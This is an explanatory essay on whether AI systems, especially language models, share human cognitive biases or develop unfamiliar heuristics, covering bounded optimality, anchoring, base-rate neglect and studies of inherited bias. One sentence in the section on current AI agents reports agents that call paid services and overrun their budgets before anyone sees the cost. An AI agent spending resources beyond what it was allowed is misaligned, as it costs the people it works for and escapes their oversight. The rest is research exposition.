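# Whether AI systems share human cognitive biases, and how unpredictable a non-human decision-maker is

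## Heuristics, biases and the worry about a differently biased AI

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or expected utility. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people for half a century and trace many of them to heuristics, which are shortcuts that give a usable answer with less information or computation than a full calculation. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also work with limited information and computing power. Whether they have shortcuts and biases of their own, and whether those make them harder to predict than people, matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing harm.

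### Shortcuts and the errors they cause

Judging distance by eye shows how a heuristic can produce a bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) point out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This heuristic usually works because distant objects look blurrier than near ones, but it biases people towards overestimating distances in haze and underestimating them in very clear air. Anyone who knows the heuristic and the weather can predict the direction of the error.

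LessWrong, a discussion forum about human rationality and AI, defines a bias as something that is always an error, while a heuristic may or may not lead to one. People need heuristics for tasks such as playing volleyball, because nobody could play by solving the equations of flight.

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The definition covers a referee who favours one team, and also a loaded coin, for which the standard is a fair coin. A judge whose errors scatter evenly in all directions is unreliable but, in this sense, unbiased. According to one critical review of *Bias*, the definition is too wide, because it includes someone who makes the same slip in every long division or keeps committing the same logical fallacy, and most people would call that person mistaken, not biased. Kelly acknowledges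 the force of the long-division case but answers that he aims to capture the theoretically important notion near the everyday word, even if the two differ in marginal cases. The wide sense is the useful one for forecasting what an agent will do, because a repeated slip in long division, once found, is as predictable as a referee's favouritism.

### Base-rate neglect

People judging whether a case belongs to some class often ignore how common the class is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, use a medical example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. A rapid Covid-19 test comes back positive for 80% of infected people and negative for 98% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test finds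 4 of them but also comes back positive for 2% of the other 9,995, or about 200 people. Only 4 of the roughly 204 people who test positive are infected, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of infection. If 1,000 people in 10,000 are infected, the same test yields 800 true positives and 180 false ones, and the chance rises to 81.6%.

Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of the participants got each problem wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. Earlier studies had found that physicians consistently overestimate what a positive result means. People often make these errors because they confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick, or because they give too little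 weight to the rarity of the disease. The sample was small, and the problems gave their figures as percentages. People do noticeably better with counts, such as "5 in 10,000", so psychologists know something about when this bias appears.

Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment that isolates the error without any medicine. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer and not a lawyer. One set of participants heard that the 100 comprised 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other set heard the reverse. The correct way to combine such information is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how far evidence should move a belief:

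odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. A given sketch is equally strong evidence whichever mixture of professions it came from, so its strength cancels out of the comparison. This leaves 7/3 divided by 3/7, or 5.44, so the odds of "engineer" should be more than five times as high for participants who heard that engineers were the majority as for those who heard that they were the minority. Both groups gave essentially the same answers. Without any sketch, participants correctly put the probability at 0.7 and 0.3. But when they read a sketch of a well-liked 30-year-old called Dick, which contained nothing relevant to either profession, they ignored the mixture and answered 0.5 in both cases.

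### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a starting number pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

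The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman report that high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. If people save computation by multiplying only the first few numbers and then adjusting upwards too little, they will underestimate the product, and more so when the small numbers come first.

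Later research has repeatedly confirmed the anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pooled 2,601 measured effects and found a large average shift of about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect is weaker, or absent, when people see a number but don't compare it with the quantity they are estimating. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, note that psychologists have not settled why anchoring happens, and that most experiments probably do not measure an individual's susceptibility reliably. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a crowd's estimates will shift towards the 65 on the wheel, but much less confident about how far any one person's estimate will shift.

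### The idealised agent and the language model

These experiments use as their standard an idealised agent that has unlimited computation, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Tversky and Kahneman explain that decision theorists treat a subjective probability as the opinion of such an idealised person, revealed by the bets that person would accept. No such agent exists, but its choices follow from its beliefs and goals, so anyone who knew both could in principle predict what it would do.

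Most of the current evidence concerns language models, which are AI systems that developers train first to predict text, mostly written by people, and then to answer and act. A language model contains a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and picks up patterns that no programmer wrote down. Developers then refine the model in post-training, where they may give it further examples from a particular field or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, and in mathematics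 and programming it can come from checking whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation with each use.

A language model learns whatever shortcuts it has during training, from a mixture of human writing and rewards, without anyone writing them explicitly.

### Armstrong's argument

The worry that such shortcuts might be strange is older than today's language models. Stuart Armstrong (2015) set it out in a short LessWrong post, *Biased AI heuistics* (the misspelling is in the title).

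Critics of the "Superintelligence" thesis, roughly the idea that AI could come to far outstrip human intelligence, said that it treats intelligence as abstract Bayesian calculation and ignores bounded rationality, meaning the limits of time, information and computing power under which real reasoners work. Armstrong sees a reason for worry in this criticism, even though a machine full of rough shortcuts could seem less formidable than a perfect calculator. The worry is about an AI that is extremely capable and also "riven with huge numbers of heuristics". If these were human heuristics, people would have some chance of understanding and addressing them, but they might not be human.

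Armstrong's example is an AI that lacks confidence in its own opinions and changes its views too fast. People often have the opposite fault. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an urn of red and white balls, two thirds of them one colour. Someone draws four red balls and one white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and the white ball halves them, so a person who began at even odds should end at 8 to 1. Most people give odds much closer to even, an error that psychologists call conservatism. An AI with Armstrong's fault would overshoot, reaching 64 to 1 if it counted every ball twice.

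A small change to Bayes' rule covers all three cases. Raise the strength of the evidence to a power k:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (strength of the evidence)^k

The idealised agent has k = 1. People who update conservatively have a k below 1, and the hasty AI has a k above 1. If k stays the same everywhere, anyone can measure it with a few urn questions and then allow for it. Armstrong accepts that this fault would probably be easy to detect, unlike many others "that we would not have a clue about".

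But the strength of the fault might also vary with the subject and the type of new information. Suppose testers find that an AI has k = 2 when it reads financial news, and they assume the same holds for laboratory results, where k is actually one half. Evidence with a strength of 8 then moves the AI's odds by a factor of about 2.8, while the testers expect 64. Their prediction would have been closer if they had treated the AI as an idealised agent and expected 8. With five subjects and four types of information, testers would already have twenty values of k to measure, and that is for a fault they know to look for.

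The argument comes down to four premises:

1. A highly capable AI will need heuristics.
2. They need not be human heuristics.
3. Unfamiliar heuristics make the AI harder to predict than either a human or an idealised agent.
4. An AI that is harder to predict is harder to keep safe, so the risk rises.

The post itself is more tentative. It is framed as a "what if" question, and its conclusion is that our ability to predict or control such an AI "may be very limited". The premises are easier to test as flat claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true, so the sections below test each one separately.

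Whether a capable AI will need heuristics depends on how far real hardware falls short of what an idealised agent's calculations would require, and on what the best program for that hardware would look like. Computer scientists study the second question under the name of bounded optimality.

In response to the post's claim that an AI's heuristics need not be human, a commenter asked whether an AI would have human biases if programmers gave it human heuristics. A reply said that the heuristics might arise from efficient machine learning instead of being programmed in, and that an AI that started with human heuristics might quickly modify them away. Language models make this question harder than it was in 2015. Their developers do not write the heuristics, but the models learn from text full of human judgement.

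Armstrong argues that people have two ways of predicting a decision-maker, and that neither works for an AI with unknown biases. They can predict a person's behaviour from known human biases, such as a high estimate after the wheel lands on 65, and an idealised agent's by working out the best action. An AI with unknown biases will depart from the best action, and the direction can't be inferred from human biases. One commenter doubted the premise, arguing that heuristics are easier to compute and so might be easier for an outsider to predict.

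Another commenter asked why it would matter if we fail to recognise the AI's biases, given that humans function with theirs. The person who replied assumed that the AI would function at a high level, despite its biases or even because of them, but thought that ensuring it behaves well had become harder "because we just got worse at predicting its decisions".

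## Why any reasoner with limited computing power needs shortcuts

Armstrong's first premise is that a highly capable AI will need heuristics, because an agent usually has to act long before it could finish the full calculation. On most problems, no computer comes close to finishing. The best program for an agent therefore depends on its hardware, which is one reason an AI's shortcuts might differ from human ones.

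### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares four standards that the designer of an AI system might aim for.

A perfectly rational agent always chooses the best action given its beliefs. It need not know everything, but it must finish its calculations instantly. Because computation takes time, perfect rationality is impossible outside trivial environments.

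Calculative rationality requires only that an agent eventually return the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Much of AI theory at the time guaranteed no more than this, and engineers who wanted a program that played well had to rely on trial and error.

Under metalevel rationality, a reasoner also optimises its own thinking. A chess program that did this would examine only the continuations that most improve its move within the time limit. But choosing those continuations is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, so doing it perfectly reintroduces the delay. Rough versions, such as the limits chess programs place on how far they look ahead, are useful but not guaranteed to be the best available.

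Bounded optimality avoids this regress by looking for the best program, where the other standards look for the best action or the best train of thought. With the utility function written out, the definition is:

best program = the l in L_M that maximises V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

Here M is the machine, with its speed and memory, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs program l, including any time it does nothing because it is still computing. E is the environment, or a range of environments weighted by their probability. U is the score the designer gives to outcomes, and V is the expected score of the behaviour.

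Slowness counts against a program because bounded optimality scores its behaviour, not its conclusions. Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behaviour, which some program produces on time on a given machine. Perfect chess is computable but not feasible at tournament speed. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. Only a tiny share of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected tournament results. So a bounded-optimal program always exists, even if nobody knows which one.

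A toy case from the same work shows how the best program depends on the deadline and the machine's speed. An agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the deadline falls after 4 seconds, the agent should use the 2-second rule, and if it falls after 8 seconds, the 7-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule scores 0.25 on average, while the 7-second rule alone scores 0.21, because the agent that runs the shorter rules has a rough answer ready if the deadline comes early. If the machine runs twice as fast, the 7-second rule takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best choice for the 4-second deadline too, although neither the world nor the goal has changed.

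Russell and Subramanian proved their results only for simple agents of this sort, such as a mail sorter that must read a postcode before the next letter arrives. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach with richer sets of programs. They also expected that the details of the best designs "may be rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in finding them. Training a neural network is roughly this kind of search, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best program.

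### Shortcuts in current AI agents

An AI agent today is typically a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. According to Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), such an agent generally cannot compute the best plan over all possible futures. It has to settle for a course of action that looks good enough, which the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called satisficing. It also has to choose how much computation, money and human attention to put into the decision. Agents can misjudge this, and Foster describes some that call paid services and overrun their budgets before anyone sees the cost.

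Some experimental evidence suggests that language models take shortcuts under load. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, gave models a version of the beauty contest game, in which each player has to anticipate what the others will guess. The models worked through the calculation exhaustively under a light load but switched abruptly to simplified rules under a heavy one. This is the change one would expect if reasoners with limited computing power need shortcuts, although the models were early by current standards and a change in their answers does not establish what computation produced them.

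Mukherjee and Chang call this use of heuristics instrumental, because it matches resources to the task. They contrast it with mimetic absorption, in which a model picks up a shortcut from human data whether or not the shortcut saves any work. Limited computing power explains only the instrumental shortcuts. A small system that plays chess in 100 dimensions would need them and a large one that plays tic-tac-toe would not, but either could copy shortcuts from human data.

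### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have turned the same theory on people. In the approach that Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out, the brain takes the place of the machine M. For a single decision, the best heuristic h is the one that maximises:

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

The comparison covers only heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The equation counts against each heuristic the time and attention it uses, because these are then unavailable for the next decision. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly solved this equation already and left people with simple rules, so people don't solve it in their heads. Since those processes drew on limited experience, the rules should suit the situations people have met, and may fail in a laboratory.

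A person can show anchoring bias while making good use of limited time. Someone who starts from a first guess and adjusts it step by step should stop when the next adjustment would add too little accuracy to justify the time it takes. The final estimate then stays somewhat too close to the first guess. Many anchoring effects are consistent with this stopping rule.

This kind of analysis starts with a description of the problem and a guess at which mental operations people have and how much effort each one takes. The researcher derives the best heuristic, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two disagree. This revision is a weak point, because a researcher who can adjust the assumed effort after each mismatch can fit many patterns of behavior. A prediction made in advance is better evidence, and Lieder and Griffiths report one. A computer method for deriving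 optimal strategies, applied to choices between bets with hidden payoffs, produced a heuristic that nobody had described before. The heuristic is to look only at what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and take the first one that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used it specifically in the kind of problem for which it is optimal.

This matters for AI because an outsider can sometimes work out an agent's unfamiliar shortcut from its task and resources, without first watching its mistakes. But the method is far from complete. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

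### How many samples to take

People often answer as if they had considered only one or two possibilities. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses a study in which participants predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for, say, 45 minutes. The median answer was close to an ideal Bayesian reasoner's, but individual answers were spread out as though each participant had recalled a cake or two and based the answer on those. The paper suggests that considering so few possibilities can be sensible, because each extra one takes time to imagine.

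Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel and imagines how the traffic might be. Each imagined scenario, or sample, independently favours the better route with probability 0.6, and the majority decides. One sample picks the better route 60% of the time. With three samples, at least two must favour it, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Five samples raise this to 68.3%. Let the better route be worth 1 and the worse route 0, and subtract a cost for every sample:

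| Samples | Picks the better route | Net value at 0.05 per sample | Net value at 0.0001 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.498 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.433 | 0.682 |
| 101 | 97.9% | −4.071 | 0.969 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per sample, one sample is best, because two more would add 0.048 and subtract 0.10. Three samples are better than one only when the penalty is below 0.024. Above 0.10, the driver should guess without sampling. At 0.0001, a hundred or so samples are easily better than one, and the best number is around 167. Russell and Subramanian proved the general rule that, when the penalty for time is fixed, a reasoner should run the single procedure whose quality, minus the penalty for its running time, is highest.

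The problem is the same in both columns, so two agents with identical goals and evidence should use different shortcuts if one of them thinks 500 times faster. Someone who had studied only the slow agent would expect the fast one to make mistakes 40% of the time, when it makes them about 2% of the time. But both agents decide by majority vote and neither leans systematically towards the bridge or the tunnel, so the difference in speed changes how long they think without making either agent's method strange.

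Long thought helps less in Vul and colleagues' own model than in this example. In the model, even the better option pays off only as often as a sample favours it. If that probability is 0.6, deciding from one sample earns 0.52 on average and unlimited samples earn only 0.6. Sampling's only drawback in the model is the time it takes. Someone with 100 seconds, who needs one second to act and one second per sample, can make 100 random guesses and expect $50 at a dollar per correct answer. Taking one sample each time leaves room for only 50 decisions, which would earn $50 only if every one were right. If a mistake loses as much as a correct answer earns, a single sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

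### Why machine shortcuts might differ

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces the character of human thought to three limits. People have less than a million hours in a lifetime to learn. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity for computation. People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they depend on language and teaching.

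Machines don't necessarily share these limits. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. The language model GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person over 5,000 years of nonstop talking to produce. Developers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

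Griffiths thinks that habits that look essential to intelligence may come from human limits. For example, people break a long task into subgoals because planning all the way to the end would take too much computation. An agent with enough computing power could skip the subgoals. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they could not tell what the moves were for. Griffiths explains that such a move may only slightly raise the chance of winning, many steps later. For the Rubik's cube, computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but the solutions fill a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods use subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and fit in a short booklet.

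Even AlphaGo's strange-looking moves came from shortcuts. It could not search a game of Go to its end either, so it relied on neural networks that had learned to judge which positions looked promising. Human players did not recognise its heuristics, which is the possibility Armstrong raised.

Griffiths' account also implies that machines should resemble people when they face the same limits. His example is a space probe that must act on its own with little power and slow communication. An AI agent with little time and money also shares some human limits, although it can draw on far more recorded experience than any person.

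### Why they might converge

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues emphasize the environment more. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that work by exploiting how information is structured where people use them. They call this ecological rationality. If good shortcuts depend on the structure of the world, agents facing the same world might end up with the same ones.

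A fielder running to catch a high ball seems to support this. The fielder can reach the landing spot without considering wind, spin or distance, by watching the ball and adjusting speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, point out that dogs do the same with Frisbees, and that bats, birds and dragonflies hold a constant angle to their prey. Although these animals have very different brains, Griffiths' three limits apply to all of them, so their shared solution does not help decide between his view and Gigerenzer's. A machine with radar and a fast processor might instead calculate where the ball will land.

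Gigerenzer's better evidence comes from prediction with little data. Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It goes through the cues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that differs between the cities (perhaps only one has a top-league football team). Tallying counts the cues that favor each side, giving them equal weight. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of both rules with multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue. Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, regression most closely fit the data used to fit it, but both simple rules predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, against 7.7 for the other two methods.

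Regression does worse here because weights estimated from a few examples partly reflect chance. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, relate this to the bias–variance dilemma from statistics. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its conclusions vary with the examples it is given. A crude rule has a fixed bias but varies less, and with little data the lower variation can reduce error more than the bias adds to it. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, also found that a few training examples were enough for substantial progress in learning simple rules.

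Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that ignoring information can improve accuracy even when gathering and processing it takes no effort. So a machine and a person who had seen the same thirty cities would have the same reason to ignore most of the cues.

But a machine can often see far more than thirty examples. Early research found that tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, the cues overlapped, and there were no more than about ten examples per cue. With more data, estimated weights become more reliable and the case for ignoring them weakens. In these contests, tallying was beating regression, not the idealised agent. A Bayesian reasoner with accurate starting beliefs would already discount weights based on a handful of cases, and could not expect to do worse by having more information. The results therefore support crude rules over some more elaborate ones, but they do not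 show that a perfect reasoner would need them.

### What each view predicts

The definition of bounded optimality includes both the machine M and the environment E, so Griffiths, who asks what happens when M changes, and Gigerenzer, who asks what happens when E changes, can both be partly right. They would expect different results if researchers kept a task fixed and gave an AI steadily more data and computing power. On Griffiths' account, the AI's strategy should become less like the human one, then more like it again if the researchers reduced those resources. On a strong reading of ecological rationality, its strategy should stay roughly the same until the environment changes.

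The evidence so far suggests that the answer varies by domain. In Go, where the rules never change and a machine can generate as much experience as it needs, an unfamiliar style of play emerged. Where the situation keeps shifting, old data lose their value and a machine has less of an advantage. *Psychological AI* describes a simple algorithm, based on the human tendency to rely on the latest information, that predicted flu substantially better than the big-data algorithms of Google Flu Trends. The simple algorithm's designers put the human shortcut in deliberately, so its success shows that the shortcut suits the problem but doesn't show that a machine would find it unaided.

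Russell and Subramanian also speculate that a good design should remain good across a wide range of machine speeds, unless the machine is so small that every change matters or so powerful that it can compute the ideal choice. If so, faster chips alone would not keep making AI stranger. Their guess was about added speed and memory, though, and not about the ability to copy experience from one system to another.

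An AI and a person may also face different environments even when they do the same job. The AI's shortcuts come from its training examples and rewards, which can differ a lot from the circumstances in which people acquired theirs. I therefore expect their shortcuts to converge mainly where both have little data and the task rewards both for the same things.

### Whether enough computing power could remove the need

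Computers already have enough power to solve some small, closed problems without shortcuts. A computer can check every possible game of tic-tac-toe, and a table of solutions to the Rubik's cube removes the need for judgement. In Vul and colleagues' model, an agent that could sample without spending time or effort should take infinitely many samples and make the best possible decision every time.

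Most problems grow much faster than computer speeds do. Vul and colleagues note that there are more than three million ways to connect six variables by cause and effect, and more than a billion ways to connect seven. A reasoner that checks every possibility therefore needs a machine 300 times as fast to handle one more variable in the same time. The chess program that is 10^50 times too slow would need its speed to double about 166 times, even though chess has simple rules and no hidden information.

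Faster computing cannot remove every limit. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point to the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. An agent that has to predict what other software will do can face this problem. They also mention Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. That seems less important for everyday decisions, since an agent can often act well without a proof.

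Faster hardware would let an AI calculate answers that people have to estimate, but it would still need shortcuts for larger problems, including some that people have never been able to attempt. If its competitors ran on equally fast machines, it would also need shortcuts to anticipate them, because they would think as far ahead as it does and it could not simulate all of them in full and still have time for its own decisions.

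## Human biases that language models copy from text

Armstrong's second premise is that an AI's heuristics need not be human. Today's language models look like a counterexample, because they learn from a large record of human judgement and pick up some of its errors. An inherited bias is one that a model acquires from human behaviour in its training data. If models inherited every human bias and had no others, anyone who knew the psychology of human decisions could predict a model's mistakes about as well as they could predict a person's.

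### From human text to a model's choice

Suppose that many of a model's pre-training texts describe people turning down a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them $5. The model learns to predict a refusal after such an offer. When a user later asks it to choose, it generates its answer in the same way, so it may refuse as people do. But the training text also includes textbooks explaining that accepting the toss makes money on average. Whether the model accepts or refuses depends on the wording of the question and on later training.

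Language models can also pick up biases from human raters. Developers often reward a model for answers that raters prefer, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that raters rely on simplified, often short-sighted reasoning. Standard methods do not separate the raters' more reliable judgements from their less reliable ones. If hurried raters favour answers that fit a mental shortcut, the reward strengthens that shortcut in the model.

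There is good evidence that pre-training captures human behaviour, including errors. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychological experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability various models gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models, which have had only pre-training, predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison.

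The average loss from post-training was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But it is growing. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted people better than older ones. These figures cover many kinds of behaviour, including word recognition, so they do not measure biases alone. Reasoning tasks had some of the largest losses, and Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human heuristics with correct answers on these tasks.

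### Which stage of training plants a bias

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where biases come from by swapping instruction examples between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each base model on its own set of examples and on the other model's set, using three random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If the biases came from the instruction examples, models trained on the same examples should have had similar scores.

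Models that shared a base were more alike than models that shared instruction examples. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base scored 0.104, by instruction examples 0.028, and at random 0.014, so the groups overlapped a lot even when sorted by base. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. All these models are small and old by current standards. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so swapping their instruction examples cannot show how much of the difference came from the text they learned from.

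The results for belief bias count against simple copying. People show this bias when they judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, regardless of its logic. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean bias in the human direction, both base models scored close to zero. After instruction training on their original examples, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, the reverse of the human bias, even though OLMo had learned from human text. Most of the swapped versions were biased in the same direction as the original version built on the same base model. Later training brought the bias out, but the base model seems to have influenced its direction.

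### Copying choices that reveal no preference

The most direct demonstrations of copying come from Yechiam and Tarabeih's *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026). They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They ran 400 separate sessions, 200 with each model, and in half of them they told the models that people favoured Tanas instead.

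The models took the sure amount more often when it came in the currency people favoured. The paper reports this effect as 0.61 standard deviations in one place and 0.82 in another. The models followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions when the sure amount was worth as much as the lottery, and in 17.0% when it was worth half as much.

This need not be irrational, since a currency that people like might have some advantage that nobody mentioned. A further 400 sessions removed that excuse by reversing the numbers, so that people now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Let r be the value of one Tana in Tenits:

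- Choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas implies 11 > 12r, so r is below 0.92 and people really do value Tenits more.
- Choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas implies 12 > 11r, so r is below 1.09 and people could value the currencies equally or even prefer Tanas.

The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, with an effect of 0.72 standard deviations. In every session, GPT-4o inferred in its written answers that people preferred that currency.

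### Loss aversion copied from papers that call it a bias

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Psychologists measure it with λ, the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. Someone with a λ of 2 minds losing $5 as much as they would enjoy winning $10. Someone with a λ above 1.2 would refuse a bet on a fair coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, because 5λ is then greater than 6, even though the bet gains 50 cents on average.

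In 800 sessions, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models a report of an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or gain seeking, the opposite tendency. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The models then accepted or rejected tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In another 800 sessions, the models read either the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion or no abstract before they answered.

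| What the model read | Average λ, GPT-4o | Average λ, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.257 | 1.742 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.218 | 1.742 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.072 | 0.940 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.785 | 1.170 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.043 | 1.047 |

The size of the experiment made almost no difference, although 43 people are weak evidence about people in general. Tversky and Kahneman found that people also neglect sample size.

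The abstracts matter more for the argument because they describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o had a λ of only 1.09 without an abstract, so abstracts about strong loss aversion made it much more loss averse. In another 400 sessions with the full papers, its λ was 1.52 after the paper reporting the strongest loss aversion and 1.08 after the one reporting the weakest. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models.

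But the models in the experiment with papers had instructions to use only the information provided, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer in line with the paper. All these experiments also included the human behaviour in the prompt, so they show how models treat reports of human choices, not what the models had already learned in training. In the currency experiment, copying weakened when it cost money. When GPT-4o considered all the coin tosses together, the reported human behaviour made a difference only where the possible loss equalled the possible gain. Both models date from 2024, and a newer model might copy less.

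### Large surveys of human biases

Surveys avoid some of these problems by testing for many biases without describing human behaviour first. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses 30,000 tests to cover 30 biases. Each test has two versions that differ only in the feature expected to cause the bias. In one test, a marketing manager has to choose what share of a budget to spend on social media. The anchored version first asks whether the share will be more than 87%. The difference between the two answers measures anchoring. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models.

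*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and analysed more than 2.8 million responses. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, but the improvement levelled off above about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The amount of this effect is less clear than its direction, because the paper's abstract says that large size can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, while its conclusion says by up to 39.5%.

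More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. Availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) fell from about 28% of answers with the shortest prompts to 13% with the most detailed. But overattribution (explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances could explain it) rose from 33% to 46%, and the extra detail may have caused this by drawing attention to the misleading cues.

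These percentages depend on what counts as biased. One question asked who was more likely to be a photographer, Benjamin, who had tattoos and casual clothes, or James, who dressed formally. Knipper and colleagues counted "Benjamin" as biased and "it could be either" as unbiased. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin is more likely to be the photographer by Bayes' rule. The survey also didn't include versions of its questions without the misleading feature, so some of the weakest models' "biased" answers may have been guesses. The survey is good evidence that many models give answers resembling human errors, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

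### Looking for biases inside the network

If models store inherited biases in a consistent form, researchers might be able to detect a bias before it affects an answer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a form in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, covering four families of bias: errors of judgement, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as picking the first option.

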